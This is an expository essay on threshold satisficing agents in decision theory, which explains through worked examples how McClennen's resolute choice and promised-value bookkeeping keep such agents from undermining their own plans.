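# Resolute Commitment to Plans as a Repair for Agents That Accept Any Option Above an Expected-Value Threshold

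## What is a threshold satisficer, and how does it undo its own plans?

A satisficer settles for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, an American economist and cognitive scientist, brought the idea into economics in the 1950s as an alternative to the usual assumption that people maximise, or always pick the option they rank highest. A threshold satisficer is a simple formal version. It accepts any option whose expected value is at least a fixed number, and it is indifferent among all the options that qualify. Some writers on artificial intelligence are also interested in such agents, because an agent that stops at "enough" seems less likely than a maximiser to exploit its surroundings for every possible gain.

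The rule is easy to apply to a single choice, but it can go wrong over a series of choices. The agent accepts a plan because the plan is good enough, then partway through does something that brings the plan as a whole below the threshold, even though every option it accepts meets the threshold. The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which an agent carries out its original plan without judging it again, suggests a repair. How much needs repairing depends on the details of the failure.

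### Values, lotteries and plans

Decision theorists use numbers called utilities to represent how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how these numbers are assigned with the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This is also the lottery's expected utility, or expected value, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability, here 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

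The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the traveller's preferences would be the same. A threshold therefore has meaning only relative to a scale. A traveller who accepts anything worth at least 0.7 on the first scale accepts anything worth at least 3.8 on the second.

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of choices and chance events, with a node for each. A plan, or policy, specifies what to do at every choice node that might come up. Because a plan fixes all of the agent's choices, it amounts to a single lottery and has an expected value. Judging a plan ex ante means judging it from the start, before any chance event has happened.

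An agent facing a decision tree could compare whole plans in advance and pick one, or it could choose at each node as it arrives there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether a tree and a table of its plans depict the same decision problem. The two procedures normally lead to the same choices for an agent that maximises expected value, but they can lead to different choices for a threshold satisficer.

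### The acceptance rule

Write $V(x)$ for the expected value of an option $x$, and $t$ for the threshold. At any node, the threshold satisficer accepts every available option with $V(x) \ge t$ and takes one of them. The rule doesn't determine which one, so something else has to, such as habit, convenience, the order of the menu, or a random draw.

The rule also doesn't specify what to do at nodes where no option reaches $t$. An agent can then take the best option available, or it can treat all the options as equally unsatisfactory and take any of them. These two variants usually behave alike, but they behave very differently in a few cases that matter.

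Both variants appear in the literature. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, lets the threshold vary with the menu but never exceed the utility of the best option. For an agent with a fixed $t$, this amounts to lowering the threshold to the utility of the best available option whenever $t$ is out of reach, which is the take-the-best variant. Tyson points out that maximising is then a special case of satisficing, in which the threshold always equals the maximum utility on the menu. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) uses the take-anything variant in an algorithm for agents that learn from rewards. When the average reward of every action is below the aspiration level, the algorithm picks an action at random. It matches the threshold satisficer only in this fallback, because when some action reaches the level, the algorithm picks the one that looks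 best, whereas a threshold satisficer has no preference among the actions that reach it.

Simon had a somewhat different agent in mind. In a passage that Tyson quotes, he set out to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. Someone looking for dinner in an unfamiliar city, for example, walks until they find a restaurant that will do instead of comparing them all. Some later formal work keeps that element of search. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), an agent is satisfied by an expected reward above a threshold it sets for itself, and it has to find out by trial which of several gambles offers one. The threshold satisficer discussed below knows every probability and every value from the outset. Its trouble with plans comes from the acceptance rule alone, so better information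 or faster computing would not fix it.

### The coin example

Suppose the threshold $t$ is 10 and the agent faces a fair coin toss. On tails it gets 9 and has no choice to make. On heads it chooses between A, worth 12, and B, worth 10.

There are two plans. "A on heads" is worth 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 12 = 10.5, which clears the threshold, and "B on heads" is worth 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 10 = 9.5, which doesn't. So only the first plan is acceptable before the toss. Once the coin lands heads, the 9 is no longer possible, and A (worth 12) and B (worth 10) both clear the threshold. An agent that judges afresh is indifferent between them and may take B. If it does that on heads, it follows the plan worth 9.5, which it would have rejected before the toss.

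The rule doesn't require the agent to take B. Suppose that on heads it takes B with probability $q$. Its policy is then worth $10.5 - q$, so an agent that breaks the tie with an even random draw gets exactly 10 and still passes. Only an agent that leans towards B falls short. But this result depends on the numbers. If A is worth 11.5, "A on heads" still passes at 10.25, but an even draw lowers the policy's value to 9.875, which fails. A lean towards the poorer option is also plausible, because the option that only just qualifies may be cheaper or easier, and an agent that breaks ties by convenience would then favour it.

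The damage is plainer if the agent first chooses between a sure 10 and the coin toss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines naive choice as setting out on a plan that looks choice-worthy now, without considering whether one would later depart from it. A naive satisficer has two acceptable plans, to take the sure 10 or to toss and take A on heads. It may well toss, and then take B when heads comes up. An agent disposed to do this gives up a sure 10 for a policy worth 9.5.

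### The independence axiom

The agent's behaviour violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, must not change which of the two the agent prefers. Formally, $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ if and only if a lottery that gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise is at least as good as one that gives $Y$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise, for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. The rationale is that both lotteries share the $Z$ part, so only the part where they differ should count. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy independence, completeness, transitivity and continuity chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

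People break the axiom too. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the famous case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many people prefer the riskier option, even though the two options still pay the same on those tickets.

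In the coin example, the common part is the 9 on tails. A and B are equally acceptable by themselves, but when each is mixed with the 9 at even odds, the mixture with A passes and the mixture with B fails. Indifference has become a strict preference, which violates the axiom.

A threshold satisficer violates independence only mildly. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of independence, and the weakest rules out only an outright reversal, in which an agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ but prefers the mixture with $Y$ to the mixture with $X$. The satisficer never does this, because whenever it strictly prefers $X$, both $X$ and the mixture with $X$ have higher expected value than their alternatives. It does violate the stronger versions, which require indifferences to remain indifferences and strict preferences to remain strict after mixing. With $t$ at 10, for example, it prefers a sure 10 to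 a sure 9, but it is indifferent between them once each is mixed evenly with 20. Gustafsson derives an outright reversal from the milder violation, but the derivation assumes that an agent always prefers a prospect to the same prospect made slightly worse. The satisficer doesn't meet that assumption, since at the same threshold it is indifferent between 12 and 11.9.

At any single moment, the satisficer is a maximiser of sorts. Under take-the-best it picks whatever has the highest $\min(V(x), t)$, which is expected value capped at $t$. Under take-anything it maximises a score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Either way, its ranking of the options is orderly. The violation arises because the agent averages over the outcomes before applying the cap. If it capped each outcome at 10 before averaging, it would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a bounded utility function. It would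 then value A and B at 10 each and both plans at 9.5, so by its own standards it would lose nothing by switching between them. The same goes for an agent that maximises the probability of getting at least 10, since that is expected utility with a utility of 1 from 10 upwards and 0 below. People sometimes also call these agents satisficers, but neither has the threshold satisficer's trouble with plans.

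The link between independence and plans is a general one. The economist Peter Hammond established it in 1988, and Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, gives an accessible account. Consider two properties that an agent might have. One is dynamic consistency: at each node it does what its earlier plan said it would do there. The other is separability: its choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from there on. Hammond showed that an agent with both properties must satisfy independence. An agent that violates independence has to give up at least one of them, and the satisficer that judges afresh at every node keeps separability and loses dynamic consistency. (Resolute choice goes the other way and gives up separability.)

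*Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) argues that artificial agents should be dynamically consistent because such agents can reach the optimum by acting on an optimal plan. A satisficer does not aim for the optimum, but it similarly gains little from an adequate plan that it won't act on.

### Four ways to depart from a plan

Some departures from a plan do no harm, and a short calculation separates the harmless from the harmful. Take a node that the agent reaches with probability $p$. Say that from this node on the plan is worth $v$ and some alternative is worth $w$. Departing from the plan here changes the ex ante value of the whole by

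$$p \times (w - v)$$

and by nothing else, provided that neither the chance of reaching the node nor the prizes elsewhere in the tree depend on what the agent would do there. (The proviso excludes set-ups in which, say, somebody predicts the agent's choice on heads and fixes the prize on tails accordingly.) In the coin example the change is 1/2 × (10 − 12) = −1, which takes the plan from 10.5 to 9.5.

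Each of $v$ and $w$ is either at least $t$ or below it, which makes four cases.

| Plan from here on | Alternative | What the satisficer does | Value of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least t | at least t | indifferent, may switch | can rise or fall |
| below t | at least t | switches | rises |
| at least t | below t | stays with the plan | unchanged |
| below t | below t | take-the-best: goes to the higher; take-anything: indifferent, may switch | take-the-best: never falls; take-anything: can rise or fall |

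The coin example belongs in the top row. For the second row, suppose a plan pays 14 on tails and 8 on heads, for an expected value of 11, and an option worth 10 is also available on heads. If heads comes up, the agent drops the plan and takes that option. This raises the overall expected value to 12, so the agent is better off for undoing its own plan. In the third row, the agent rejects the alternative and keeps its plan.

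The two variants differ in the bottom row. Suppose tails yields 16 and heads offers a choice between 6 and 2, both well below the threshold of 10. The gamble has an expected value of 11 if the agent takes the 6 and 9 if it takes the 2, so only the plan to take the 6 meets the threshold. Under take-the-best, the agent takes the 6 as planned. Under take-anything, it has no reason to prefer either option, so it may take the 2 and bring the gamble's expected value below the threshold.

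In the table, every fall in value comes from a choice between options that the agent regards as equally good. If a satisficer strictly prefers the alternative, then either the alternative passes and the plan fails, or both fail and the alternative is worth more. In both cases $w$ is greater than $v$, so the departure raises the value of the whole plan. Only a departure made out of indifference can push that value below $t$. The same holds for a series of departures. Each one is a switch from the plan that the agent was following when it reached a node to some other plan, and the total change is the sum of the terms $p \times (w - v)$. Only the indifferent switches can contribute a negative term.

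A maximiser of expected value can also change its mind out of indifference, but only when $w$ and $v$ are equal, so switching loses no expected value. The satisficer is indifferent among all options with an expected value of at least $t$. This is the only difference between them here, so a repair has to govern only how the agent settles ties and can leave its strict preferences unchanged.

### When no commitment is needed

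Even a switch between two options that both pass does not always bring the whole plan below the threshold $t$. After the switch, the plan is worth $p \times w + (1-p) \times r$, where $r$ is the average value of the outcomes that do not go through the node. Since $w$ is at least $t$, the plan can fall below $t$ only if $r$ is below $t$. In the coin example, $r$ is the 9 on tails.

The satisficer therefore needs no commitment if every node offers at least one option worth $t$ or more. In that case, an agent that chooses node by node, without a plan, ends up with a policy worth at least $t$. Here, a branch with nothing left to decide counts as a node with a single option, and a lottery with no choices after it counts as a single prize at its expected value.

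Working backwards shows why. At each of the last nodes, an option worth at least $t$ is available, and the agent accepts nothing less. One step earlier, a chance event leads to several of these nodes, and an average of values that are all at least $t$ is itself at least $t$, whatever the odds. An option that leads to that chance event is therefore also worth at least $t$, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the first node. This holds for every variant, because the agent never needs the fallback.

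The coin example fails the condition only because tails offers nothing better than 9. If tails offered 10, even "B on heads" would pass. Commitment matters only when some branch falls short of $t$ and the plan relies on another branch to make up the difference. Here heads must yield at least 11 for the plan's expected value to reach 10, since 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 11 = 10. That minimum is the promised value of the heads branch. A, at 12, exceeds it, but B, at 10, falls short.

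When a single chance event is followed by at most one choice on each branch, a take-the-best agent gets at least $t$ wherever $t$ is available and the best option on the remaining "short" branches. Its expected value therefore falls below $t$ by at most the sum, over the short branches, of each branch's probability times the gap between $t$ and its best option. In the coin example this limit is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and "B on heads" falls short by exactly that much. If the short branch had a probability of 1/100 and paid nothing, the limit would be 0.1, which is fairly small.

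A take-anything agent has no such protection, because it may accept the worst option on a short branch. Suppose a short branch has a probability of 1 in 100 and offers a choice between 9 and −1,000, and the agent accepts an option worth exactly 10 on every other branch. Its policy has an expected value of 9.99 under take-the-best, but the value can be as low as −0.1 under take-anything.

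## What is resolute choice, and what does it give up?

Edward McClennen proposed that agents that drop their own plans should instead carry them out, even at a node where they would choose something else if they had never adopted a plan. He called this resolute choice. He introduced the idea in 1985, and *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990) made it part of a general theory of choice over time. In that theory, the independence axiom follows from several conditions on how an agent should choose as it moves through a decision tree. Each condition looks plausible, but they can conflict, and weakening one of them defeats the usual argument for independence. Resolute choice weakens separability, the condition that an agent's choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from there.

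### Three kinds of chooser

McClennen compares three ways of handling a clash between an earlier plan and a later preference. A myopic chooser takes each decision as it comes. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and adopts only a plan it will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then acts on it. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* takes the contrast between myopic and sophisticated choice from the economist Robert Strotz, whose writing in the 1950s was largely about people who overvalue near-term consumption.

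*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes "myopic" from "naive", though many writers use the terms interchangeably. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make, whereas a naive agent considers all the plans before it starts. The satisficer that tosses the coin intending to take A is naive in this sense.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, illustrates the difference between naive, sophisticated and resolute choice with Hammond's example of a potential addict, who most wants to drink for a while and stop before it does any harm, but can't stop after starting. A naive person starts drinking, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. Neither gets their first choice. A resolute person would drink and then stop, which by assumption this person can't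 do alone. Etchart-Vincent therefore distinguishes two uses of outside help. Throwing the bottles away supports the second-best decision not to drink, while getting someone to enforce the stopping point supports the plan the person preferred. McClennen's resolute chooser carries out the preferred plan without such help.

He describes this as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", a passage quoted in Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998). Jaffray points out that strict obedience to the first self is only one such arrangement. The selves could also compromise, with each accepting a limited loss for a shared goal. A threshold satisficer needs only strict obedience, because the later self in the coin example gives up nothing it values.

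### The three choosers and the coin

Suppose the threshold is still 10 and the agent can take a sure 9.8 instead of the coin toss. The only plan that passes is to toss and take A on heads, which is worth 10.5.

The naive satisficer tosses the coin intending to follow that plan. If it always takes B on heads, its policy is worth 9.5, less than the 9.8 it turned down.

The sophisticated satisficer asks what it would do on heads. Its preferences show only that it would accept either option, so it cannot count on choosing A. It also needs to know how it settles ties. If it takes B nine times in ten, tossing is worth 10.5 − 0.9 = 9.6, and under take-the-best the agent chooses the sure 9.8. It then misses the threshold even though one of its plans would have met it. If it takes B only three times in ten, tossing is worth 10.2 and meets the threshold. Foresight works better when the sure option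 is worth 10, because the agent can then fall back on an option that meets the threshold. Without a sure option, foresight is useless because the agent has no earlier choice to adjust.

Strotz's sophisticated chooser follows consistent planning, which Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, describes as backward induction (solving the tree from its last choices to its first) combined with a rule for breaking ties. The rule matters little for most agents, but the satisficer's whole problem consists of ties. If ties go to the option that looked better from the earlier node, the sophisticated satisficer can count on A, so it tosses and gets 10.5. But this is hard to distinguish from resolve, since the agent takes A on heads only because of a ranking it made before the toss. Siniscalchi puts the rule for ties in a separate axiom. Building it into the definition of sophistication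 would bring back a version of the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, under conditions that nearly all the standard alternatives to expected utility meet.

The resolute satisficer adopts the plan to toss and take A, and on heads it takes A because that was the plan. Its policy is worth 10.5. The plan only breaks a tie here, whereas McClennen's resolute agents often have to pass over an option they would otherwise strictly prefer, and most objections to his theory concern those cases.

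### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved the theorem connecting independence with behaviour in decision trees. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates it with three premises. The agent must have an answer for every logically possible finite decision tree. It must behave in the later part of a tree as it would if that part were a whole tree. Only the consequences of its behaviour may matter, so the shape of the tree makes no difference by itself. An agent that meets all three premises has a preference ordering that obeys independence, and if it also meets a continuity premise, it maximises expected utility.

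Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, derives independence from separability, dynamic consistency and plan reduction. Plan reduction means, roughly, that the agent chooses among the plans in a tree as it would choose among the single lotteries they amount to. Hammond calls plan reduction consequentialism, but Jaffray and Etchart-Vincent use that word for separability, so Faria's division is safer to follow.

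Suppose an agent prefers A to B when offered that choice on its own. It now faces a decision tree in which, with probability $p$, it reaches a node offering A or B, and otherwise it gets a third prize, C.

By separability, the agent takes A at the node, because only A and B remain and it prefers A to B. By dynamic consistency, the plan it adopted at the start must have been to take A. By plan reduction, adopting that plan means that the agent would also choose the lottery "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" over the lottery "B with probability $p$, otherwise C". So its preference for A over B survives mixing with C. The argument has to work for any A, B, C and $p$, so Hammond needs the agent to have an answer for every tree.

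Now take an agent that prefers A to B alone but prefers the mixture with B. It must break the derivation somewhere:

- A naive agent breaks dynamic consistency. It adopts the plan to take B, and at the node it takes A.
- A sophisticated agent breaks plan reduction. It knows that it will take A at the node, so it treats the plan to take B as unavailable, although it would pick that plan from a list.
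- A resolute agent breaks separability. It adopts the plan to take B and takes B at the node, although it would take A if it had come to the same choice in any other way.

Etchart-Vincent instead calls an agent dynamically consistent only if it makes the same choices in a decision tree as it would if it had to fix all its decisions at the outset. Naive and sophisticated agents both fail this standard, although a sophisticated agent never departs from a plan it has adopted.

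Some theorists reject plan reduction for another reason. Faria defends rejecting it for people who care about when they learn the outcome, such as someone who would rather keep hoping for a while. For that person, a two-stage lottery differs from a single-stage lottery with the same odds. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate reduction in practice, though giving it up makes probabilities in a decision tree awkward to work with. Rejecting reduction doesn't help a threshold satisficer, because the satisficer's expected values already average over all the stages.

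The conditions in the derivation conflict for a satisficer because it can accept both A and B. Separability lets it take either option on heads, so dynamic consistency requires both plans to be acceptable at the start. But under plan reduction, the plans are worth 10.5 and 9.5, and only 10.5 meets the threshold. If tails paid 10 instead of 9, both plans would meet it and there would be no conflict in this tree, but Hammond's theorem concerns all trees.

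Hammond argues for keeping every premise because agents can have second thoughts in real decisions. An agent without expected-utility preferences may revise its plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime". He nevertheless names Machina and McClennen as two of the few critics who have fully understood the theory. In *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov argues that rejecting independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent. The derivation supports this, because an agent can reject independence and still carry out every plan it adopts.

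In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) proves a newer version of the theorem, again deriving independence, this time from the requirement that a rational agent avoid consequences it could have predicted it would regret. Hammond leaves Simon's satisficing for later work because an agent with limited powers sees only part of its decision tree and can face consequences it could not have predicted. This exemption doesn't cover a threshold satisficer, which sees the whole tree.

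### The price of giving up separability

Suppose two resolute satisficers have each tossed a coin, got heads, and now face a choice between A and B. In the first agent's toss, tails was worth 9, and its plan was to take A. In the second's, tails was worth 10, both plans met the threshold, and it happened to adopt the plan to take B. Their prospects are now identical, yet the first takes A and the second takes B. An observer who knew only those prospects could not tell which agent would take which option, and neither could the agents if they had forgotten how they got there.

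Resolute choice can also require more computation. An agent that respects both separability and dynamic consistency can solve a decision tree backwards, settling each last choice by itself and then moving one step earlier. Jaffray notes that this method, known as dynamic programming, is no longer valid once choices at different nodes depend on one another. The agent may then have to compare whole plans. If a chance event has ten possible outcomes and each leads to a choice between two options, there are ten choices to settle but 1,024 plans. A satisficer needs less computation because its plans have expected values, so working backwards still finds the plan with the highest one. If that plan falls below the threshold, all the others do too.

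### Machina's alternative

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina proposed another way to give up separability. In his account, a risk the agent has already run still affects its preferences, even if the risk didn't materialize. The agent doesn't need to hold itself to a plan, because its later preferences already agree with its earlier ones.

Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, describes such an agent. It ranks gambles by the sum of their best and worst outcomes, and it derives its preference at a later node from the one it had at the start. Changing a payoff on a branch the agent can no longer reach can reverse its preference at the later node.

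In the coin example, after the coin lands heads, Machina's agent still takes into account the 9 that tails would have paid. It values A as part of a gamble worth 10.5 and B as part of a gamble worth 9.5, so it strictly prefers A. If tails had paid 10, the two gambles would be worth 11 and 10, and the agent would be indifferent between them. A resolute satisficer is indifferent between A and B in both cases and takes whichever one it planned to take.

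A resolute agent therefore needs to remember only its plan, while Machina's agent needs to remember the odds and payoffs of the branches it didn't reach, along with any choices it would have made there. But Machina's agent doesn't need a plan, so it would still take A if it reached heads without one. A resolute agent in that position would have no plan to guide its choice.

On Jaffray's reading of resolute choice, the agent's preferences at each node concern only what lies ahead, but its choices also take the rest of the tree into account. This describes a resolute satisficer well.

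### The independence money pump

The practical argument for independence is that a trader can exploit anyone who violates it. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $1 million (A) to an even chance of $3 million (B), but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is A and B made conditional on an event with probability 2/3, so this person prefers A on its own but B when both depend on that event.

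Suppose the person starts with the mixture that contains B, which gives them B if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Before the event, they can pay a trader $100 to make no further offers. They would keep the same gamble but lose the $100 whether or not the event occurs. If they decline and the event occurs, the trader offers them A in exchange for B.

A sophisticated person reasons backwards and sees that they would accept the swap, because they prefer A to B. Declining the first offer would therefore leave them with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying $100, so they accept the first offer. They end up with the gamble they started with, minus $100, when they could have kept it for free by declining both offers. The fee must be small enough that they still prefer the gamble after paying it, but such a fee should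 exist if they strictly prefer one mixture to the other.

A naive person declines the first offer, intending to keep the gamble, and then accepts the swap if the event occurs. They pay no fee but get the two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they ranked below the other gamble from the start.

A resolute person plans to decline both offers and does, so the pump stops at the second offer. Because this person will hold on to B if the event occurs, declining the first offer keeps the original gamble, and the $100 would buy protection against something that isn't going to happen. Gustafsson lists separability among his argument's assumptions, and a resolute agent rejects it. He also argues that nobody can rationally be resolute in this way, which is a separate dispute.

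The sum at stake can be much more than $100. In one of Siniscalchi's examples, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and balls 12 to 100 pay $1 million whatever the agent does. If the agent takes a "safe" action before the draw, balls 1 to 11 pay $900,000. If it doesn't, and one of those balls is drawn, it can choose between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of the eleven balls and nothing on the other. Before the draw, the agent wants to take the sure $1 million. But it knows that it would choose the gamble after drawing a ball from 1 to 11, so it takes the safe action.

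### Does the pump reach a satisficer?

A threshold satisficer never prefers A alone and B in the mixture, so the pump doesn't apply to it directly. Gustafsson also has an argument for the satisficer's milder violation, in which the agent is indifferent between A and B alone but prefers the mixture with A. He subtracts a fee from both prizes in the mixture with A, so that the agent ranks the result strictly between the two original mixtures. Since the agent is indifferent between A and B alone, it should prefer B to A minus the fee. But in the mixture it should still prefer A minus the fee to B. Its preference is now fully reversed, so the pump can run on B and A minus the fee.

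The first step fails for a take-anything satisficer because it needs an option strictly between two others, and this agent sorts options into only two classes, those that pass and those that don't. The mixture with A pays 12 on heads and 9 on tails, so it is worth 10.5. With a fee of 0.3 it is worth 10.2, which passes, so the agent considers it exactly as good as the mixture without a fee. With a fee of 0.7 it is worth 9.8, which fails, so the agent considers it no better than an option worth 9.5.

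A take-the-best satisficer gets past that step because it ranks failing options by their value, so 9.8 is worse than 10.5 and better than 9.5. The argument fails at the next step, which requires the agent to prefer B, at 10, to A minus the fee, at 11.3. Both pass, so the agent is indifferent. A larger fee doesn't help. The agent prefers B alone only when A minus the fee is worth less than 10, and then the mixture with B is also worth more than the mixture with A minus the fee.

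A trader can still take money from a satisficer. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that pays 12 on heads and 9 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the trader can offer it 10 in exchange for its 12. Both amounts are above its threshold, so the agent may agree. If it always does, the expected value of its policy drops from 10.5 to 9.5. But the agent never strictly prefers the swap, so the trader can't be sure that it will accept.

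The closest thing to a real pump needs a sophisticated take-the-best satisficer that is known to accept such swaps every time. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away in exchange for 0.7 on either outcome. Paying leaves the agent with a gamble worth 9.8, and declining leaves it with a policy worth 9.5, so it strictly prefers to pay. Declining both offers would have left it with 10.5, which it ranks above 9.8. The trader profits in every outcome, much as in the original pump, but here the agent's preferences permit the swap on heads without requiring it. If the agent reliably settled the tie the other way, it would have no reason to pay.

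A take-anything satisficer with the same habit would strictly prefer to pay any fee up to 0.5, because the gamble would still meet its threshold. But it would lose nothing by its own ranking, which treats 10 and 10.5 as equally good. Gustafsson himself says that it is not irrational to freely lose money if one doesn't prefer to have more of it. If a satisficer of either variant resolves before the toss to keep the 12 on heads, and does so, it can turn the trader away without paying, and its policy keeps an expected value of 10.5.

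## How could an agent carry its plan from one choice to the next?

A resolute satisficer that gets heads takes A, worth 12, over B, worth 10. Both options clear its threshold, so the remaining choices alone give it no reason to prefer A. It must have remembered something from before the toss. This could be the whole plan, a record of what the rest of the tree was supposed to contribute, or just the value that the branch ahead has to provide.

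### Storing the whole plan

The simplest method is to store the plan as a table with an entry for every choice node the plan can reach. In the coin example, the table has one entry, which tells the agent to take A if the coin lands heads. At each node, the agent looks up the entry and follows it. If the plan was worth at least $t$ at the start and the agent follows every entry, its behaviour is also worth at least $t$.

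Tables can get very large. Suppose an agent faces twenty coin tosses with a choice after each one, and its plan may depend on the whole sequence so far. There are 2 possible sequences after the first toss, 4 after the second, and so on, so the table needs more than two million entries. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) describes the same growth for a principal who steers a learning agent over many steps, where the memory needed to store a history-dependent policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

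Often the agent can store less. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, use a known result that any policy with a memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected total. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state of the world, not on how the world got there. If many histories lead to the same state, the agent needs only one entry for all of them, though that entry may have to be a random draw between actions.

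With a table, the satisficer also chooses among the good-enough options at the start, so it can't decide when the time comes to take a more convenient or more cautious one.

### Recording what the other branches contribute

The agent could instead remember how the plan was going to reach $t$. Take a node $n$ that the agent reaches with probability $P(n)$. Let $C(n)$ be the planned contribution of everything else, which is the sum, over all the outcomes that don't go through $n$, of each prize times its probability. If the branch from $n$ onwards is worth $v$, the whole plan is worth $P(n) \times v + C(n)$. This is at least $t$ exactly when

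$$v \ge \frac{t - C(n)}{P(n)}.$$

The right-hand side is the local threshold at $n$. The chance of reaching $n$ and the prizes elsewhere must again not depend on what the agent would do at $n$. In the coin example, tails contributes 1/2 × 9 = 4.5, so the local threshold on heads is (10 − 4.5) / 0.5 = 11, which A passes and B fails. The agent has to remember only $C(n)$ and $P(n)$.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, derive an equivalent formula to resolve a puzzle from the operations researcher Haviv. In Haviv's example, a system has an even chance of entering a regime where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever anyone does. Otherwise it reaches a node where the decision maker chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time. The expected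 share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Planning to choose b breaks this limit, because the expected share is then 15%, the average of 20% and 10%. But a decision maker who started at the node would choose b, since 10% is under the limit.

This is the coin example with a ceiling instead of a floor, and the arithmetic works the same way. The bad regime uses up 0.5 × 20% = 10 of the 12.5 points, so the limit at the second node is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5%, and only action a meets it. Chong and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, who thought b was intuitively the right choice and blamed the form of the constraint. They also suggest that constraints should apply only to things the decision maker controls. A satisficer that took this advice would ignore the 9 on tails, judge heads against 10 and accept B. But it would then have a different goal, because the threshold would no longer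 apply to the whole gamble.

The formula divides by $P(n)$, so it gives extreme results at unlikely nodes, as Chong and colleagues also point out. Suppose $t$ is 10 and the agent reaches a node with probability 1/100. If the other branches average 9.9, this one has to deliver 19.9. If they average 10.2, it only has to deliver −9.8, so the agent may accept a substantial loss there. The formula is correct in both cases, because the agent's goal concerns only the average.

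A more serious problem arises when the plan is worth more than $t$. Suppose $t$ is 11 and the agent can choose between 12 and 10 whichever way the coin lands. It plans to take 12 either way, so the plan is worth 12. On heads, the agent counts on 6 from tails, so its local threshold is (11 − 6) / 0.5 = 10 and it may take the 10. The same calculation lets it take the 10 on tails. An agent that would do both has a policy worth 10, which is below its threshold. It has used the same surplus twice, and since the coin lands only one way, it never sees the mistake. The formula is safe when the agent departs from its plan at a single node. To use it at every node, the agent has to divide the surplus among the branches before the toss.

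### Passing a promise forward

The promised-value method does this division as it goes along. Before starting, the agent works backwards through the tree and finds, for each node $n$, the highest expected value $H(n)$ that it could get from there. If $H$ at the first node is below $t$, no plan reaches the threshold and the method stops. Otherwise the agent starts with a promise of $t$ and follows three rules:

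1. At a chance node with promise $m$, give each branch $i$ a promise $m_i$, no higher than $H(i)$, so that the sum of $p_i \times m_i$ equals $m$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the branch.
2. At a choice node with promise $m$, take any option $o$ with $H(o) \ge m$ and carry $m$ forward. Alternatively, draw at random among several options, giving each a probability $q_o$ and a promise $m_o$, no higher than $H(o)$, so that the sum of $q_o \times m_o$ equals $m$. Then carry forward the promise of the option drawn.
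3. At a final prize, stop.

If the promise $m$ at a node is at most $H$ there, following the rules from that node on gives an expected value of at least $m$. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the agent holds a prize worth $H$, and $m$ is at most $H$. Now suppose the claim holds for every node with fewer steps left. At a chance node, each branch has an expected value of at least $m_i$, so the node's expected value is at least the sum of $p_i \times m_i$, which is $m$. At a choice node, a single option gives at least $m$, and a random draw gives at least the sum of $q_o \times m_o$, which is $m$.

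The agent can also follow the rules wherever it ends up. At a chance node, $H(n)$ is the average of the branches' highest values and is at least $m$, so the agent can start from those values and lower them until the average is exactly $m$. At a choice node, $H(n)$ is the value of the best option, so at least that option qualifies. The promise at the first node is $t$, so the whole policy is worth at least $t$.

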